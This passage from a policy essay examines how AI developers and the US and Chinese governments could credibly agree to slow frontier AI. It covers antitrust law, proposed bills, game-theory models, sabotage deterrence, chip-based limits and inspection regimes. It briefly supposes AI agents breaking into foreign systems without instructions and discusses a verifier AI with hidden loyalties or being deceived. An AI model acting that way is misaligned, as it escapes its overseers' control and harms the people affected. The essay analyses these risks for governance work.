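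Punishing every company that takes risks can help in that middle range. When the risk is below 33 percent, it holds back development that is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues therefore modeled a binding safety agreement that companies could choose to sign, with punishment only for signatories that broke it. They found that this produced socially beneficial outcomes at every level of risk in a short race, whether other companies or an institution did the punishing.

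This is a good argument for giving developers a way to bind themselves, but a weaker one for doing nothing more, because the model, like Fudenberg and Koh's, counts only the companies' own losses from a disaster. The model also assumes that competitors can legally make such an agreement.

### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

In a June 2026 essay, the Anthropic Institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why the company's lawyers might advise against it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning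 without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement, but for the same reason rivals can't rely on one another to pause. If the companies sign a formal pact, a court may condemn it *per se*. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. That would be easier to defend than a pact, though one company's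 failed test would still restrict another company's output.

Rivals would need commitments, notification, verification and penalties to make a pause work, but Felstead points out that the same features would help to prove an illegal agreement.

Safety may not be an accepted defense even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient about AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company would have to spend years in court to find out, and if it lost, it would owe private plaintiffs three times their damages, or $1.5 billion if customers proved that a pause had cost them $500 million. Developers may therefore face more legal risk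 from agreeing to slow down than from breaking their own safety rules.

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four consumers filed the first such lawsuit, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and includes no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They cite Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

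The case looks weak because the executives endorsed pacing only in general terms and announced no joint limit. Exchanging more specific promises would have been more useful to rivals, but it would also have strengthened the plaintiffs' case.

### Exemptions, guidance and what companies can do alone

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The Trump administration was hostile to the AI companies' own request for a broader exemption, calling it "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also doubted the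 companies' sincerity (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics of big business, who usually disagree with the administration, shared its view, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

Most of the antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favorable letter would reduce the risk of a federal case, but it wouldn't bind European authorities or stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing.

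Altman started without waiting for any of this. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. The company can do this without an agreement, so antitrust law is hardly an obstacle. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

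Altman is right about much of the safety work, but not about a shared limit on the speed of AI development, which is the part rivals most need to make credible. The safest legal route to such a limit is a statute. If Congress requires every developer to stop at some threshold, a company that stops is obeying the law, not conspiring with its competitors. In June, Felstead thought such a statute was the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

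### The routes on offer in December 2026

By December Congress had three serious proposals before it, and Amodei had published principles for a fourth. Amodei wants the law to require:

1. a risk assessment whenever a developer starts training a new frontier model or using it internally;
2. testing by government agencies or by organizations they license;
3. embedded evaluators at every frontier developer;
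4. a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones;
5. a way to pace the frontier, by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

The government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the result as close to a license to train. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a much weaker version of the fourth principle.

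AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes limiting computing power directly. One of its options would require a developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The developer would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent, so any capability research it hid there would help its competitors too. Auditors would therefore not have to decide which research really concerned safety.

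The three federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how much else they require. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

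| Route | Main requirement | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | A 60- to 90-day wait, and safeguards that match capabilities | Embedded evaluators, agencies and licensed testers | The government can block training, internal use or release |
| AI Futures Project's compute rules | About 5% of compute for capability research | Auditors inside the company, and whistleblowers | Penalties, at a level left open |
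| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department regulator | The government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Commerce Department regulator | The government can block the model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluations, and possibly limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the company | Blocked models, and liability for unintended harm to others |
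| California's SB 53 | A published framework, and incident reports within 15 days | State officials, with help from whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | A published framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | State officials | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar to California's | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Civil penalties |

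The state laws make developers more open and hold them to their own rules, but they don't limit the speed of AI development. Among the federal proposals, only the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Developers might use those months to race, as they might before the end of any pause.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about what to limit. Parekh notes that Amodei was still considering limits on research compute in September, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer. The AI Futures Project also saw the appeal of judging risk directly, and its post describes a cap on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example 1 percent a month, as the ideal if a government could run it well. Even at that cap, three companies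 operating at the limit for 17 months would together have about a 40 percent chance of causing one. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

But assessors would have to estimate risks that nobody knows how to measure, while companies pressed them for favorable answers. A government could also use such judgments against a company it disliked, which is harder with a compute rule that treats every company alike. Lifland now favors compute caps over Amodei's thresholds. I think compute caps make promises more credible, because a rival can predict how an auditor will count chips much better than how an agency will judge a safety case. Their main drawback is that a cap set at a fixed percentage gains most of its extra time early, when AI is less capable and the time is less useful.

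All of these routes depend on the people who do the checking. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have had the largest developers hire a licensed private verifier. Every six months, the verifier would have reported to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. That is better than the White House Accord, under which auditors report to the company's own board. But the developer would still have chosen its verifier, and six months is nearly as long as the response window that Gan's example requires.

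Government testers can also be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that requires testing before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Under that framework, the center couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would barely restrain developers. If a model needed approval, as under the MONITOR Act, delays would hurt the developer, giving the industry a reason to want the agency properly staffed.

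### Rules written by the leaders

The most common objection is that the leading companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic has provided some evidence for this with a draft bill it had been circulating to lawmakers, which *Politico* published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's November principles go much further, but legislators would do well to judge the company by the bills it lobbies for.

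In September a coalition including the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards. This answers part of the objection. Exempting small companies is another partial answer. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the earlier FRONTIER Act required audits every six months only for developers that had earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development in three years.

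A rule that slows everyone equally protects whoever is ahead, but a waiting period may not. If it covers only models that go beyond the current frontier, as Amodei's wording suggests, the leader has to wait while followers use their new models immediately. A leader that supports such a rule gives up part of its lead, which makes its support more convincing.

### A guarantor that may prefer speed

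A government that wants to win the AI race is a poor guarantor of an agreement to slow it. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Even if a law passed, it would only shift the commitment problem from the developers to the government, because developers would have to trust the government to keep enforcing it.

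A statute is at least harder to undo than an executive order. Repealing a law takes a vote of both houses and normally the president's signature. A president who dislikes a law can still enforce it weakly, and all three federal proposals would put the new regulator in a department the president controls. It therefore helps to have enforcers the president doesn't control, such as state attorneys general and people who sue for damages. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from liability. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

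Congress has less power over foreign developers. It could keep their models out of the American market, but it couldn't stop them from training more capable ones. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would have less capable American models to learn from and weaker methods to steal. That would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone but not eliminate it, since they also do their own research.

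## The United States and China without a common enforcer

Congress could make Anthropic and OpenAI slow down together, but no legislature or court has authority over both the United States and China. Any agreement between them therefore has to rest on their own interests or on some substitute for an enforcer. By December 2026 the two governments were talking about AI regularly, though neither had publicly accepted a limit on how fast its developers could advance.

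### What the two governments had agreed

Trump and Xi had discussed AI guardrails once in 2026 without signing anything (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, officials held a first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Xi then visited Washington, and each government published a list of results.

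The American and Chinese lists of what the leaders agreed nearly match on AI. In the White House version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese version, in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel and adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses the term "AI".

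The channel could keep an accident from becoming a confrontation. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese computer system without instructions, Beijing could ask Washington whether anyone had ordered the break-in. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

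Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention guardrails, but reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

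The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a more concrete result, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

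| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Written down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Established, with the next exchange by November | Agreed, with the next exchange in November | Yes, in both governments' lists |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed | Yes, but without saying which incidents count |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump said some were needed | Xi called for coordination on safety risks | Only China's summary of Xi's remarks |
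| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent said the leaders agreed | Xinhua doesn't mention it | In no statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America |

None of this slows AI development. In the same interview, Bessent said that American developers had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in other countries. Fearon's work on bargaining suggests that agreement here would be easy, since neither side needed to fight over terms it didn't expect anyone to enforce.

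The talks still have some value. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts welcomed working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Any serious limit would need officials on both sides who know each other and can work out how to verify compliance.

### Would either country stop if the other did?

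Researchers disagree about what each government would want to do if it were sure the other was slowing down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the think tank RAND, models two identical countries. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*, from adopting the technology later. If only one accelerates, the slower country still develops AGI first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *c* from dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

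A country that accelerates alone raises its expected winnings by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 12 when *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3. If *c* is 8, each country gets 70 when both go slowly and 62 when both accelerate, but one that accelerates alone gets 74. Each therefore accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 62. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would do better if neither defected.

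If *c* is 20 instead, accelerating alone brings only 62, so a country that trusts its rival to go slowly will go slowly too. If the rival accelerates, the country gets 50 by accelerating too and 38 by holding back. The report's model allows either this case or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on whether the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost, though the report's title suggests a prisoner's dilemma.

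*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the race is a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the case where *c* is 20. It starts from the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The stronger that argument is, the more dangerous the race becomes. A system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. A rival that saw such a system coming would have reason to attack before the system was ready. Even a state that kept control might lose its democracy to the few people in charge of the system.

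In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the state that cooperated gets 0. A state should then cooperate if it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification could be enough. In the earlier example with *c* = 20, it would need to be 60 percent sure. All of these numbers are illustrative, so governments can't use them to decide how good inspections have to be.

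Roussel and colleagues' argument that a moratorium could serve each state's own interests depends on an assumption about how much danger the second country adds by accelerating. In Abraham and colleagues' model it adds none, because *c* is the same whether one or both countries accelerate. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can sometimes do better by pausing even while its rival races. Extending the RAND example shows how the three positions differ.

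| Cost when one country accelerates | Extra cost when the second joins in | What a country does if accelerating gains it 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | Accelerates, whatever the other does |
| 20 | 0 | Goes slowly if it trusts the other to |
| 20 | 15 | Goes slowly, whatever the other does |

The dispute is therefore mostly about how large the danger is compared with the advantage of winning, and whether a second racer makes the danger worse. A second racer probably does, since a close race leaves both sides less time for safety. But a government that expects its rival to lose control of its AI anyway may see little reason to hold back.

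Roussel and colleagues also consider the case where one country is ahead. They find that the leader may pause while the follower, which has a small chance of overtaking, keeps going. A joint pause is more stable if the winner would gain a smaller advantage, or if there is more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The rapid progress of 2026 has presumably reduced that doubt.

The decision depends on how leaders see the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but the poll doesn't show what Xi or Trump thinks. Critics of a moratorium point out that shortly after a public call to prohibit superintelligence, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a path to it backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

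Countries in a prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate if they can respond to each other's moves. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI and end the contest. Suppose that until then each country earns 3 per round if both go slowly and 1 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 5. With *c* = 8, the threat to accelerate forever after a breach keeps both countries at the slow pace as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below about 64 percent. A round is the time it takes to detect and respond to a breach. Slow inspections raise the chance of AGI in each round by making the round longer, and faster progress raises it too.

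### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Without a common enforcer, each country could punish the other directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies and, in the extreme, bomb data centers. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to make such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

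The threat of sabotage requires no treaty, and it makes a breakout less valuable. But it works only if the side making the threat can tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI development, and if the sabotage would do lasting damage. Copies of a model can survive the destruction of a data center, and the researchers' knowledge almost certainly would.

A threat to attack a rival's project may also be hard to believe until it is too late. Suppose that losing the race would do a country 100 units of harm, that an attack would stop the rival's project half the time, and that the expected harm from retaliation is 20 units. Attacking is worthwhile only if the country thinks the project has more than a 40 percent chance of succeeding. By the time it has that much evidence, the project may be nearly finished.

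Mueller's comparison with Japan in 1941 applies here too, because a government that believes defeat is otherwise certain can persuade itself to launch a disastrous attack. A government can also make the reverse mistake of doubting the technology, in which case it won't attack and so won't deter anyone. *The Manhattan Trap* treats preventive attacks more as a danger of racing than as a way to keep the peace. It argues that a state might hope to keep a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike from turning into a nuclear war. That hope makes the first attack more likely, and it could easily be wrong.

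Sabotage threats can also undermine the other substitutes. A country that expects an attack has reason to hide, bury or disperse its data centers, which makes inspection harder. Inspections that locate the chips also show the other side where to attack, a particularly severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

### Chips that enforce the limits themselves

An agreement could instead build its limits into the chips. In a proposed design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a separate processor monitors whether an AI chip is used within agreed rules, and a sealed enclosure protects the chip and processor from tampering. The design could keep the chip out of any training run larger than the agreed limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes agreements in which the devices only prove compliance from those in which they also enforce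 the rules. The parties could change the rules by jointly signing an update.

The device would ease two of the problems that have troubled earlier agreements. It could confirm that a chip had obeyed a limit without revealing what the chip had computed, so inspectors would learn few secrets. It could also stop a prohibited run immediately, whereas an inspector has to report the breach and wait for governments to respond.

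The main weakness is chips without the device. Both countries already own large numbers of them, and a government could keep some hidden or make more in secret. Old chips eventually become less useful, but a government that saved them for a breakout might need only one successful run. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not built a secret way around the controls. Neither government would be likely to accept the other's sealed device on faith, so the two would probably have to agree on a design that both could inspect, then take apart random samples of finished chips.

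The United States might hope to spread such devices by selling China chips that contain them. But Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under license, while it tried to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind. If that's right, the United States still has something to offer in a negotiation, but China's reluctance to depend on American chips suggests it would be even less willing to buy chips that could enforce American demands.

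### A pause with inspectors

Other proposals would stop the most dangerous work and send inspectors to verify that it has stopped. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses "Plan A" for the case in which governments want a strong international agreement. The agreement would largely end the race, slow AI development for perhaps ten years, and greatly increase work on safety and security.

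Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, have written a more detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, monitor smaller ones, and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence or help people evade the limits. People could keep using existing AI models. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

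The cluster limit is extremely strict so that inspectors have time to find hidden chips before those chips reach the banned amount of computation. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the banned amount, which would give inspectors a good chance of finding them. A hidden cluster of 1,600 chips would need only 18 days.

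The limit weakens as training methods improve. If a new method does the same work with a tenth of the computing power, the hidden cluster of 16 chips needs about six months instead of five years. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to inspect than data centers. A few researchers need no special building, and an inspector who looked for them everywhere would see much of what a country wants to keep secret.

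*The Manhattan Trap* presents a more hopeful view of verification, because it assumes that a superintelligence project would be distinct from the rest of a country's AI industry. Satellites could find the huge data centers, and whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring devices in chips could catch what satellites missed. The assumption of a distinct project was reasonable in December 2024, but by late 2026 companies were using the same frontier models to serve customers and to speed up their own research, so inspectors couldn't simply find one separate project and close it. The paper acknowledges that spreading training across many sites, or training with much less computing power, would make control harder.

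Inspectors also can't punish a breach. MIRI's draft would let members take protective action against a country that persisted, which brings back the threat of sabotage or force. *The Manhattan Trap* predicts that governments that understood the danger would rarely need to be forced. If force were needed, the agreement would depend on one nuclear power's willingness to confront another. Gan's model suggests that even if both countries comply at first, growing computing power could shorten the time available to respond until the pause collapses.

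### AI systems that make binding deals

*Freeing Thucydides* considers the possibility that AI systems could help rivals make binding deals. The title refers to the ancient historian who attributed a war between Athens and Sparta to Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power.

Suppose both governments examine an AI model, agree on the rules it must follow, and run it on computers that neither controls alone. The model could read each side's secret records, report only whether each was complying, and then erase the records from its memory, which no human inspector can do. Coe and Vaynman found that a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance. The governments could also give the model some power to enforce its findings. For example, it might hold half of the code needed to unlock each country's largest data centers and withhold it from a country that broke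 the limit.

This could help when power is shifting, because the rising side would hand over some of its future choices while it still wanted a deal. But the arrangement is binding only if that side, once it is much stronger, still cannot seize the computers, build new data centers or train a better model to deceive the old one.

The main failure comes earlier, though, because neither government could be sure that the model had no hidden loyalty to the other. Researchers can't yet read a model's intentions from its internal workings. The governments might trust a simpler model, but it might be too easy to fool. Catching every evasion might require the kind of system the agreement was supposed to delay. Governments could start by giving a model narrower jobs, such as comparing chip records or checking that a training run matches its declared purpose, and keep people in charge of the penalties.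 That would improve monitoring but wouldn't bind either government to the agreement.

### Is an agreement out of reach?

Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that a US–China agreement of this kind is not politically feasible. Events in 2026 give this view considerable support. Before the September summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement, and the two sides didn't agree on any limits. Each government treats AI as a source of economic and military strength, and the United States was tightening its chip restrictions during the talks. To China, a freeze while American developers were ahead could look like permanent second place.

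But a public position isn't always final. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes a dialogue going ahead while Trump publicly rejected the idea. By November Trump was using the word "guardrails" himself, and he and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Leaders who meet this often can change course quickly, especially after a frightening incident. Trump would still have to explain to his supporters why he had accepted limits he once dismissed.

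*The Closing Window* argues that the chance of an agreement is shrinking, and there are good technical reasons to worry about this. Each year there are more chips that inspectors would have to find, and better training methods reduce the number a cheater needs. Once China can make advanced chips in quantity, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to count them at the factory or withhold them. In Abraham and colleagues' model, cooperation also becomes harder as AGI gets closer, because each country has less future benefit to lose by cheating.

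Political support for a treaty may grow as verification becomes harder. As AI becomes more capable, leaders have more evidence of what it can do and more incidents to worry about. In 2023, a treaty would have been easy to verify but had almost no support. If one gains wide support by 2028, verifying it might be impossible. This is a reason for governments to start the technical work early. They could count chips and test monitoring devices now without agreeing on a limit, and this work would be useful if an accident suddenly changed the politics.

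### What this leaves American companies able to promise

Amodei's view is that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, so the more they slow down, the less time the slowdown can last. Suppose the lead is seven months, the average in the estimate that Finke cites. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers continued at full speed, the gap would close in 14 months. If American developers worked at 80 percent of full speed instead, it would close in 35 months. If they worked at half speed and this also reduced Chinese progress to 80 percent of full speed, because Chinese developers had less to learn from, the gap would close in about 23 months.

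An American company can therefore promise a modest slowdown without a deal with China, but probably not an indefinite pause. Its promise also needs an exception in case China comes too close. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decide for themselves when that has happened, any of them can use China as an excuse to start racing again. It would be better for one outside evaluator to compare American and Chinese models and announce when the gap had fallen below an agreed size. The evaluator could test Chinese models that anyone can download, but would know little about models that Chinese developers had not released.

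The US government may also stop a company from keeping its word. A government that regards a lead over China as its best defense could refuse to enforce a domestic limit, or press developers to abandon the limit during a crisis. Competitors that foresee this will trust one another's long-term promises less, even if the chief executives are sincere.

Domestic limits could still make an international agreement easier to reach. If American developers already had embedded evaluators and accurate chip counts, Washington could offer Beijing a working inspection system and ask for the same in return. It could also show that it could make its own companies obey, which China would need to believe before accepting a limit. But Beijing is unlikely to trust inspectors chosen only by Washington and the companies, so the United States would have to let China check some of the results itself.
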